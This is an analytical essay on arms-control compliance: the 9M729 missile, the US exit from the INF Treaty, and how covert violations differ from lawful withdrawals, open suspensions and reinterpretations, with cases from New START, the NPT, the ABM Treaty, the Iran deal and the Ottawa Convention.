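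That missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Reuters reviewed images of the debris that showed the marking 9M729 on two fragments. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst at Middlebury College, examined the images with colleagues and found that the engine, its panelling and a tube of cabling matched what he expected of a 9M729. The evidence was consistent with a 9M729 but not definitive, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*. The Kremlin referred questions to the Defence Ministry, which did not reply (The Moscow Times, *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine*, 2025).

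In February, Balmforth (2026) published ten images of fragments in *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Ukrainian law enforcement sources said the fragments came from four regions of western Ukraine. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, judged it highly likely that they were from the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors had by then confirmed in writing that the missile of 5 October flew over 1,200 kilometres, and one source reported at least four more launches on 17 February. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless treat the images as confirmation that Russia has used the missile.

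The Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing an analysis by the outlet Defense Express, reported that investigators also found debris marked 9M729 at a school in Kyiv after an attack on 24 May 2026 (*Russia Struck Kyiv on 24 May With a Rare 9M729 Missile*). The debris adds to the evidence that Russia is using the missile but reveals little about its range, since Russia can also reach Kyiv with the 9M728.

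Lapaiivka is more useful for judging the range, because it is over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Even if the Ukrainian prosecutors' figure of 1,200 kilometres is too high, a missile with a 480-kilometre range could not have reached the village from Russia. Russia could have fired from somewhere nearer, such as Belarus, but not if the prosecutors' figure is even roughly correct. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia breaks its promises, so an independent record of the flight path would strengthen the case.

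None of these launches violated the INF Treaty, which had ended in August 2019. They also do not prove what the missile could do before then. Russia had six years to fit a larger fuel tank or a lighter warhead, and could have kept the old designation. The published markings do not show when Russia built the missiles. A fragment with a production date before August 2019, from a missile that had flown beyond 500 kilometres, would be much better evidence, though it would not confirm the particular tests that Coats described.

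Still, the flights fit the American account better than the Russian one. The United States had said for years that this missile could fly far beyond 500 kilometres. To explain the flight of 5 October, Russia would have to claim that it had since increased the missile's range by a factor of two and a half. Russia very likely possessed a banned missile while the treaty was in force, though this has not been publicly proven.

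### The moratorium

After the United States left the treaty in 2019, President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones were deployed there. He invited the United States to make the same promise. Washington and its allies rejected the offer because they believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia maintained that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres and therefore fell outside both the treaty and the promise.

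In October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended, Putin proposed mutual inspections. Americans could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians could inspect American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. The inspections in Kaliningrad could have shown that the missile was not deployed there, but they would not have settled how far it could fly.

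The Russian Foreign Ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. It said Western deployments had removed the conditions for keeping the moratorium and directly threatened Russia's security, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. The ministry cited the American Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and which the US Army had taken to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. By Ukraine's count, Russia began its new series of 9M729 launches 17 days later.

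The moratorium was a voluntary promise without a notice period, so Russia could end it at any time, and it did so openly. But if Ukraine is right that Russia launched the missile twice in 2022, and the United States is right about its range, Russia was using the weapon while it still claimed to observe the moratorium.

### What makes a violation covert

Keeping a weapon secret is a covert violation only if a treaty forbids the weapon. If the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, Russia was free to hide it. The American case therefore depends on the missile's range, which was also the hardest thing for outsiders to check.

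The state must also conceal the violation so that its partner does not respond. Coats's account of the two kinds of test describes such concealment, provided that both launchers fired the same missile. Denial then keeps the partner unsure for longer. A government whose breach is discovered can admit it and destroy the weapon, which would restore some trust. Russia instead denied the violation from 2013, when the United States first raised it, until the treaty ended in 2019, and deployed the missile during those years.

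Finally, the violator gains from its partner's continued restraint. Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while it built up its own force. The size of the gain is disputable. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". But if the missile was illegal, Russia fielded a banned weapon for more than two and a half years while the United States had none. When the Trump administration announced a military response in December 2017, it limited itself to research the treaty allowed.

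This gain explains why a state might cheat when it could lawfully leave. Russia could have withdrawn, but that would have freed the United States to build the same class of missile. Staying in also made Russia look persistent. At the December 2017 meeting in Geneva, a year after Russia had deployed the 9M729, the participants agreed to work to "preserve and strengthen" the treaty.

The dispute over the 9M729 was about a fact. Russia and the United States both accepted the 500-kilometre limit but disagreed about how far the missile could fly, and Russia, having built it, was in the best position to know. This differs from an honest dispute over what a treaty means, such as the one over where research ended and development began under the ABM Treaty. Some of Russia's complaints about American drones and launchers were partly disputes of that kind.

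Russia could have made this a dispute over the treaty's text by saying that the long flights from the fixed launcher were tests of a naval missile, as the exception allowed, and that the 9M729 was a separate type with some of the same parts. The two governments would then have had to decide when two similar missiles count as one. But Russia would have had to discuss those flights to make the argument, and Coats said it refused to discuss them.

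## Withdrawal in answer to a breach: the American exit from the INF Treaty

The United States pressed Russia over the 9M729 missile for more than five years before leaving the INF Treaty. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations because of Russia's breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The two steps have different legal bases. Suspension alone would have freed the United States to build the same kind of missile as Russia, so the decision to withdraw as well is important evidence of what the administration wanted.

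### What a material breach allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention recognises two kinds of material breach: an unjustified repudiation of the whole treaty, and the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more parties, the parties not in breach can end it only by unanimous agreement. A state acting alone may only suspend it, and only if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes every party's position. The breach of a disarmament treaty is a standard example of such a radical change, according to *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Xiouri, 2020).

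Anderson (2018) explains in *Three Ways to Leave the INF Treaty* that the United States is not a party to the Convention but accepts Article 60 as customary law. The Convention sets procedures for using the article, including a three-month wait, but lawyers generally think these do not bind states that are not parties.

American officials did not call the violation "material" when they first publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Opinio Juris' *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty* (2014) took the omission as a sign that the United States did not mean to invoke Article 60. The United States did invoke it in December 2018, arguing that Russia had broken Articles I, IV and VI of the treaty and that these were essential to its purpose. If the 9M729 could fly as far as the United States said, that argument is hard to dispute, because the treaty existed to abolish such missiles.

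Lawyers were less sure how many parties the treaty had. Anderson found the American position on this unclear. Xiouri treats the treaty as multilateral because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined Russia in carrying it out. On her reading, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allowed the United States only to suspend the treaty, not to end its participation. This is presumably why the United States also used the treaty's own exit clause, Article XV.

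### Suspension and withdrawal on the same day

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the fact that China was not a party. The administration reportedly planned to leave at once, but European allies persuaded it to go more slowly, according to Anderson (2018), in *What’s Happening with the INF Treaty?*

On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared at NATO headquarters that Russia was in material breach of the treaty. He said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance, and would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding as their part of the compromise. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reported more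 than 30 earlier approaches to Russia and five meetings of technical experts, none of which Russia had initiated.

Russia did not destroy the missile, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal when the 60 days ran out. The notice named "Russia's continued noncompliance" as the source of the extraordinary events, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). The treaty would end in six months unless Russia eliminated all its 9M729 missiles and their launchers and associated equipment. This reason fits the exit clause better than the one in the ABM notice, because a partner's violation of a treaty plainly relates to the treaty's subject. NuclearBan.US's *Why isn’t anyone challenging the withdrawal?* objected that the administration had not shown the kind of emergency the clause requires, but the clause leaves that judgement to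 the withdrawing state.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal normally has to comply with the treaty until the notice period ends, as the United States did under the ABM Treaty. With the INF Treaty, the United States gave notice but also suspended the treaty, claiming to be free of its limits from the first day. Anderson had expected it to do both, because the combination came close to the "immediate withdrawal" that Trump and his national security adviser, John Bolton, reportedly preferred and that no single legal rule provided. The INF exit is therefore not a pure case of lawful withdrawal. Whether the United States was entitled to ignore the limits during the six-month notice period depends on whether Russia had breached the treaty. Aljahani (2020), in *Legality of suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, concluded that nobody could determine this without the evidence,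 and suggested arbitration, mediation or a court.

In its announcement, the United States said it was suspending "its obligations" while it called on Russia to return to compliance. This was legally odd because suspension under the Convention releases both sides from performing the treaty towards each other, as Xiouri points out. If the American suspension was valid, Russia owed the United States nothing under the treaty while the suspension lasted, so the demand that Russia destroy its missiles made sense only as a condition for reviving the treaty.

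President Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension the same day, and the Russian parliament passed a law to that effect on 18 June. A Russian official called it a response to a "gross violation" by the United States, so Russia was also relying on Article 60. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Russia disputed its legality but declared that the treaty had ended for all parties.

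### What the treaty let the United States prepare

The INF Treaty allowed both sides to research and design the missiles it banned. It was looser in this respect than the ABM Treaty, which restricted development too. In December 2017 the Pentagon began reviewing concepts for a conventional ground-launched missile within the banned range. Congress, in that year's defence legislation, required a formal programme to develop a cruise missile on a road-mobile launcher. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States told Russia about the research and offered to abandon it if Russia returned to compliance.

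This work shortened the American breakout time. In March 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would test a cruise missile in August. On 18 August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, it fired one from a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, and the missile hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres (Howe 2019, *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test*).

The missile tested so soon after the treaty's end was a Tomahawk, which the Navy already fired from ships, as Dahlgren (2019) reported in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*. That explains the quick test more simply than the possibility that the United States had been cheating as well. The Pentagon still expected to need about 18 months after the test to deploy the cruise missile, and at least five years to deploy a ballistic one. Scheduling the test for after the notice period was a modest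 sign of restraint, because by its own legal argument the United States could have flown the Tomahawk from land in February.

### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) noted that Moscow had raised similar issues before but made these allegations publicly only after the American finding of 2014. It added that an American violation would be no defence to the charge against Russia. Such a violation would, however, undermine Trump's claim that the United States had "fully adhered" to the treaty for more than 30 years. *White House Defends Against Russian Counter-Assertions of INF Violation* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2015) reports that Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, answered all three accusations in March 2015.

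One accusation concerned the missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. Some had engines from retired Minuteman II missiles, and one, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. American officials replied convincingly that the treaty allowed old booster stages for research and banned only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons. The targets had never carried warheads.

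Russia also argued that armed drones were ground-launched cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that definition fairly well. The Pentagon answered that drones return to base and fly again, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself. The distinction is sensible, but the definition does not mention reuse. The Congressional Research Service adds a weaker argument, that drones may not count as "unmanned" because people on the ground fly them. The charge is better evidence of a gap in the 1987 text than of an American attempt to evade it.

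The third charge was about the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that the US Navy uses for both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a land-based version in Romania, at the Aegis Ashore missile-defence site, which became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. The treaty did not cover the launcher on ships, but Russia argued that on land it was a banned cruise missile launcher. Russia's Foreign Ministry called this "a gross violation" in a statement reported by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

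Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, said Aegis Ashore, the land version of the naval system, lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk, and that nobody had tested it with one (Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*). The treaty's text also favored the United States, since it banned launchers of ground-launched missiles and the Tomahawk was a naval missile. However, the treaty did not require the land version to look different from the naval one, so Russia could not confirm by observation that the United States had removed the equipment.

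Independent experts took this charge more seriously than the other two. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) called it the most serious Russian complaint and proposed that Russian experts visit the sites and look inside some of the launchers. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, thought the United States was "on the verge of violating" the treaty, if it had not already done so (*After the INF Treaty*, 2017). The physicist Theodore Postol went furthest, arguing in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* (2019) that the sites in Poland and Romania could store and launch Tomahawks. But the Russian International Affairs Council's *A report from Ted Postol on US Aegis-based missile defense systems* (2019) quotes him as saying that the sites would violate the treaty "if equipped with cruise missiles". There is no public evidence that the United States ever put cruise missiles there.

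Most experts seem to have rejected the charge. A 2019 statement on the Carnegie Endowment's website called it false. *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?*, published in The Nation, acknowledged a New York Times report that "most independent experts" disputed the charge, but argued that the system could launch cruise missiles after simple modifications.

The August 2019 test strengthened Russia's argument by showing that an Mk-41 on land could launch a Tomahawk, but it did not prove that the launchers in Romania had the equipment to do so. Even on Russia's view of the law, the Romanian deployment would not have been a covert violation like the one the United States alleged, because the United States had announced the sites and Russia knew which launcher they used. The two governments disagreed about how to classify the launcher and what equipment was inside it, and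 inspections could have settled the second point. In January 2019 the United States rejected Russia's offer to exchange demonstrations, which would have covered the Romanian site, and so lost a chance to refute the most damaging charge against it.

### Enforcement or freedom to match China

China had built up a large force of intermediate-range missiles that the treaty did not limit. Supporters of withdrawal wanted land-based American missiles in Asia because air bases there were vulnerable and ships already had other missions. Sceptics replied that American ships and aircraft could cover the same targets, and that Asian allies might refuse to host the missiles.

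Russia had the same complaint about its neighbours. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed opening the treaty to other countries with missiles of the kind it banned. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) reports that the State Department later cited Russia's "anti-INF overtures" as context for the violation. Both governments had a reason to leave that did not depend on the other's conduct, but only the United States used the exit clause.

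Before October 2018, the United States appears to have been trying to enforce the treaty. Even the Trump administration called it a "pillar of international security and stability" in 2017, and it promised to lift its economic and military measures if Russia complied. Its officials also warned that the United States would not keep to the limits indefinitely while Russia broke them.

The United States withdrew from the treaty instead of only suspending it, which suggests an aim beyond answering Russia's breach. Defense One (2019) pointed out that suspension alone would have let the United States respond in kind to Russia, whereas withdrawal removed the limits permanently. A suspension could have been partial, leaving the joint commission and the exchange of notifications in place. Congress had endorsed suspension in 2018 and continued to call for Russia's return to compliance. If a later president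 wanted the limits back, the two sides could resume them after a suspension, but after withdrawal they would need a new treaty and almost certainly the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

Pompeo complained that the treaty gave an advantage to powers such as China. Before joining the administration, Bolton had argued that the United States should see Russia's breach as "an opportunity to withdraw". Anderson concluded that the violations were "as much a vehicle" for the administration's wider aims as a motive for its actions.

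Russia's breach and China were probably both real motives for the withdrawal. The breach explains why the United States stopped observing the treaty's limits, and China best explains why it gave up the option of restoring them. A wish to bring China into a wider treaty does not explain the withdrawal. As Anderson noted, the United States could have threatened to build missiles and negotiated with China while the INF Treaty was only suspended.

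### The case for staying in

Some people who accepted that Russia was cheating still thought the United States should remain in the treaty. Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms control official, told Congress that since Russia "so clearly wants out", it alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Resolve the INF Treaty Crisis*, by Pomper and a co-author, warned that the strongest retaliation could give Russia an excuse to leave, because the public had seen so little evidence of the violation. Others proposed putting more missiles on ships and aircraft around Russia, which the treaty allowed. This would have added pressure without asking European governments to host new missiles on land, a demand that had divided NATO in the 1980s.

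The United States had responded patiently to an earlier Soviet violation. In 1983 it detected a Soviet early-warning radar deep inside the country, where the ABM Treaty forbade such radars. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept complaining. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. That violation was much harder to deny than the range of a missile in a canister, because satellites could photograph the radar and its location alone broke the treaty.

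Waiting had also achieved little with the 9M729. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state, told Congress that exposing the violation had kept Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later. Staying in the treaty would have put the United States at little military disadvantage, since it had other ways to reach the same targets, and might have kept more of the blame on Russia. None of the American experts interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *The Breakdown of the INF* (2019) disputed the violation, but many thought the United States shared the blame for not doing more to save the treaty.

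Analysts still disagree about who was to blame for the treaty's collapse. In The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?* (2025), Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment attributed it to Russia's 9M729 missile, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said Washington could have accepted Moscow's 2020 offer of a mutual halt. The American refusal is weak evidence that Washington wanted to build missiles freely, because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

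### Provoked and unprovoked exits

An exit is provoked when the other party has already broken the treaty in a way that removes much of its value. States value partners who stay in a treaty because they want both sides to keep observing its limits. Once one side stops, that mutual restraint is already gone. A government that leaves at that point could be either fickle or a dependable partner that has lost patience.

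Leaving a treaty is weaker evidence of unreliability when the partner is cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dependable government would leave a treaty its partner was honouring in one case out of ten, and a fickle government in five out of ten. An unprovoked exit is then five times as likely to come from the fickle government. If the partner is cheating, the dependable government might leave in six cases out of ten and the fickle government in nine out of ten. The exit is now only one and a half times as likely to come from the fickle government, so it should change a partner's opinion much less. The American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty cited no Russian violation, so that exit was unprovoked and is stronger evidence of unreliability than the INF exit. Treating the two as equal failures of persistence overstates the case against the United States.

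One objection is that a government eager to leave a treaty can use a breach as a pretext. Bolton's record is a good reason to take it seriously. He was under secretary of state for arms control when the United States left the ABM Treaty and national security adviser when it announced that it would leave the INF Treaty. He had called for leaving the INF Treaty before he had the power to bring that about, and the breach was not what made him want to leave.

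But the Trump administration inherited the accusation from the Obama administration, which wanted to keep the treaty. NATO endorsed the finding, and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" but unavoidable after years of Russian violations. Russia had eight months between Pompeo's declaration and the end of the treaty to destroy the missile. Had Russia done so, it would have become clear whether the administration was prepared to leave over China alone.

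The objection therefore reduces the discount but does not remove it. The INF exit should still count against American persistence, because the administration chose a permanent exit when a reversible suspension would have answered the breach. It should count against it much less than the ABM exit does, if the American account of the 9M729 missile is broadly right. If the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, as Russia maintains, there was no breach. The INF exit would then also be unprovoked, and it would be worse than the ABM exit because the United States would have suspended its obligations for six months without a legal ground.

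## Cases that fit neither description

The American exit from the INF Treaty was only partly a lawful withdrawal. Other governments have dropped arms control commitments in ways that are even harder to classify. For each case, it helps to ask whether the agreement permitted the act, whether the state announced it beforehand, and whether its partners could adjust in time. The answers are all yes for the American exit from the ABM Treaty and all no for a successful covert violation.

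### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, a strategic arms treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice, but Voice of America reported that Western experts found no provision for suspending it.

Inspections under New START stopped almost three years before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in an American law journal. On 8 August 2022 the United States announced that it would inspect a Russian site. The next day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, complaining that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United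 States. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. Yet on 8 February 2023 Russia reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Thirteen days later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing.

The treaty has no suspension clause, but general treaty law allows suspension after a material breach, so the legal question remains open. The Russian Foreign Ministry claimed such a breach, saying the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count by renaming them or by converting them in ways that Russia could not verify. This would be serious if true, but the ministry tied Russia's return to "general de-escalation" rather than to a recount of those weapons, which suggests that they were not the main reason for the suspension.

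The ministry also argued that American hostility over Ukraine amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Under the passage of the Vienna Convention that Finke reproduces, such a change must radically transform the obligations that a party still has to perform. The war did not alter how many warheads Russia could deploy or what it had to report. Russia had a better argument about inspections, since it accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack bases that the treaty opened to American inspectors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, replied that inspecting one of them, the Engels air base, would yield no intelligence about the war. Even if Russia was right about the bases, that would hardly excuse it from sending data. The suspension was very probably unlawful, as the United States maintained.

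Russia suspended New START openly. It gave formal notice on 28 February 2023, a week after Putin announced the suspension in a speech, and stopped sending the required data and notifications the same day. It said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States therefore knew which duties Russia had dropped and which it claimed to be keeping.

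It is less certain whether Russia kept all of the limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024, but found that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so a minor change in its forces could have put it over. American inspectors could previously count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. Without those inspections, the United States could not settle the matter, and Russia declined to discuss it. If Russia knowingly exceeded the limit, it committed a small covert violation while already in open breach of the treaty.

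The United States could adjust to most of this. It withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures. It could not replace the inspections, which needed Russian cooperation. But a lawful Russian withdrawal would have ended the inspections too, and the numerical limits would have lapsed within three months. The unlawful suspension therefore left the United States better off than a lawful exit, provided that Russia more or less kept its word. Russia's openness about the suspension mattered more here than whether it was legal, because American planners knew what they still had to check by satellite and other intelligence.

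New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits if the United States did the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The offer was for one year, and the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

### North Korea's notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

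North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) explains that the treaty barred the country from making such weapons and required it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A party must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice before leaving.

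In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, it had been hiding work with plutonium, and inspectors had already discovered this. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) report that North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing, a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and bias among the inspectors. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it during talks with the United States.

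American officials later confronted North Korea with evidence of secret work on enriching uranium. North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave on 27 December 2002 and announced its immediate withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. The North Korean government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) blamed the United States for naming the country a target of pre-emptive nuclear attack and for cutting off heavy oil supplies. Fear of nuclear attack plainly relates to the subject of the treaty. But the statement also denied any intention of producing nuclear weapons, and North Korea tested one in October 2006.

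*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes North Korea's argument that it needed no new notice in 2003 because it had served all but one day of its 1993 notice. The argument depends on whether a state can pause a notice and resume it ten years later. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it owed the other parties another three months' notice in 2003.

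Lawyers disagree about the consequences of that defect. If Helfer is right that a defective exit has no effect, North Korea remained a party in breach. The American Society of International Law's *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing* concludes that the withdrawal was valid anyway, because a state can break its promise to give notice and still leave. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate.

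Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the treaty's notice period was meant to give the Security Council an opportunity to deal with a dangerous exit, and that North Korea left it a single day. Still, other governments had suspected North Korea for a decade and had just seen it expel the inspectors. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* counts the exposure of the secret work as a success for the treaty, even though exposure could not stop the programme.

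Both definitions apply to North Korea, but to different acts. It violated the treaty covertly and then announced an exit that probably fell short of the treaty's terms. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* calls an exit "pragmatic" when a state leaves to avoid consequences for a present or future violation, and North Korea's looks like one. The secrecy mattered more to its neighbours than the defective notice. Three more months' notice would have helped the Security Council but would not have made up for years of hidden work.

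### The 1985 reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, begun in 1983, explored lasers and other new anti-missile weapons, many of them meant to be based in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences did not cover those that used new physical principles.

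Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the argument. The treaty described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and Sofaer inferred that its articles covered only those devices. He concluded that lasers came under an agreed statement in which the two sides had promised to discuss limits on any new kind of system. On his reading, each side could develop and test such systems in space but not deploy them without further agreement.

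Critics answered that the word "currently" meant the list only gave examples, so the treaty also covered anything developed later to do the same job. They also thought it odd that two governments would ban space-based interceptors but let each other test space-based lasers. The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, as did John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American negotiators.

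Secretary of State George Shultz said within days that the broad reading was justified but that the United States would keep its programme within the narrow one. Congress later refused to fund tests that only the broad reading permitted, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading. The United States therefore claimed a freedom that the text probably did not give it, but did not act on the claim.

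The administration reinterpreted the treaty openly, so the Soviet Union could ask for little more disclosure. Its main concern was whether the text still contained the limit. Withdrawal would have given it six months' notice, whereas the United States could have acted on a new reading at once. The Soviet Union's one protection was that the broad reading, if correct, freed both sides equally. If the administration had adopted the reading in private, run the tests in secret and produced Sofaer's argument only when challenged, its conduct would have been hard to tell from a covert violation.

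### The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The State Department described the deal as political commitments, not a treaty. The deal had no withdrawal clause, but a party could take a complaint to a joint commission and, if that failed, stop performing its own commitments.

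President Donald Trump warned in January 2018 that he would leave the Iran nuclear deal unless European governments agreed to changes. On 8 May he announced that the United States was leaving, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. He did not use the deal's complaints procedure. American sanctions returned in two stages, after 90 and 180 days, to give companies time to wind down their business with Iran.

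The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal fits neither description. The deal provided no procedure for leaving, so this was not a lawful withdrawal as defined here, and Trump acted in public, so it was not a covert violation. The State Department had called the deal a political commitment rather than a treaty. If that was right, the United States broke a promise but did not violate a treaty. The deal's defenders had a legal argument because the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution, but lawyers disputed how far that resolution bound anyone.

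The open announcement of the US withdrawal helped European companies more than it helped Iran. Iran had already shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete, and a warning could not reverse those steps. It could still adjust its later conduct, and after keeping to the main limits for about a year, it began to exceed them in announced steps. Openness mattered more to Iran than whether the withdrawal was lawful, because the deal was a political commitment that gave it almost no legal remedy. But Iran most needed the United States to stay in the deal.

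### The European withdrawals from the landmine ban

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines forbids its parties to use, make or stockpile them. A state may withdraw by giving six months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. The state must fully explain its reasons in the notice, as Helfer notes. A state at war when the six months run out remains bound until the fighting ends.

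Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. Finland followed in July and Poland in August, and the last of the withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five states border Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine. Their ministers had said publicly for months before giving notice that the threat from Russia had grown. Legally and procedurally, these are ordinary lawful withdrawals.

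The five governments' withdrawals from the mine ban convention are a hard case because the treaty partners and the adversary are different states. The United States left the INF Treaty in response to a Russian breach, but Russia had no obligations under the mine ban convention to break. The other parties, such as Norway or Austria, had no reason to fear Finnish mines, but the withdrawals risked weakening the convention's authority.

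Legality therefore matters more to the other parties than openness. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention while it was at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. It was as open as Finland and had a far more urgent need, but several other parties objected. If they accepted a suspension in wartime, the rule against leaving during a war would mean very little, and they would lose more than one state's participation.

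### An exit prepared in secret

A state could stay within every limit of a treaty while secretly making every preparation the treaty allows. It could design a banned weapon, train the crews, buy the machine tools and store the parts. It could then give proper notice and be ready to assemble the weapon on the day its withdrawal takes effect.

Suppose the treaty requires six months' notice and the weapon normally takes two years to build. A partner that receives the notice expects to face the weapon in thirty months but will face it in six. If the partner needs two years to respond and starts on the day of the notice, it will have no answer to the weapon for eighteen months.

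The state has complied while bound and has truthfully told its partner when it will stop keeping the limit, so it passes the usual test of candour. But it misled its partner about its breakout time, which the exit clause does not require it to disclose. The partner could argue that such preparation breaches the duty to perform a treaty in good faith. This would be difficult to prove, because a state may make the same preparations in case the other side withdraws.

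Real states usually prepare in view of one another, not in secret as in the imagined case. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published when New START expired, estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. Each government knew the other could do this. The treaty also counted launchers that were not deployed, to stop either side from expanding quickly.

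Treaties can close part of this gap by restricting preparation, as the ABM Treaty did by limiting development and testing. Finke sees the same problem in time-limited agreements on AI, where developers who expect the limits to lapse could use the last months to prepare. He suggests the limits might have to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce.

### Legality and openness

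| Case | Did the text permit it? | Did the state announce it beforehand? | Could partners adjust in time? | What mattered more to partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START suspension, 2023 | Very probably not | Yes, by a week | Mostly, but not to the loss of inspections | Openness |
| North Korea's NPT exit, 2003 | A right to leave, but probably not without fresh notice | The exit by a day, the earlier violations never | Barely | Openness |
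| ABM reinterpretation, 1985 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, since no tests followed | Legality |
| Iran deal exit, 2018 | No exit clause, and disputed legal force | Yes | Companies could, Iran only in part | Openness |
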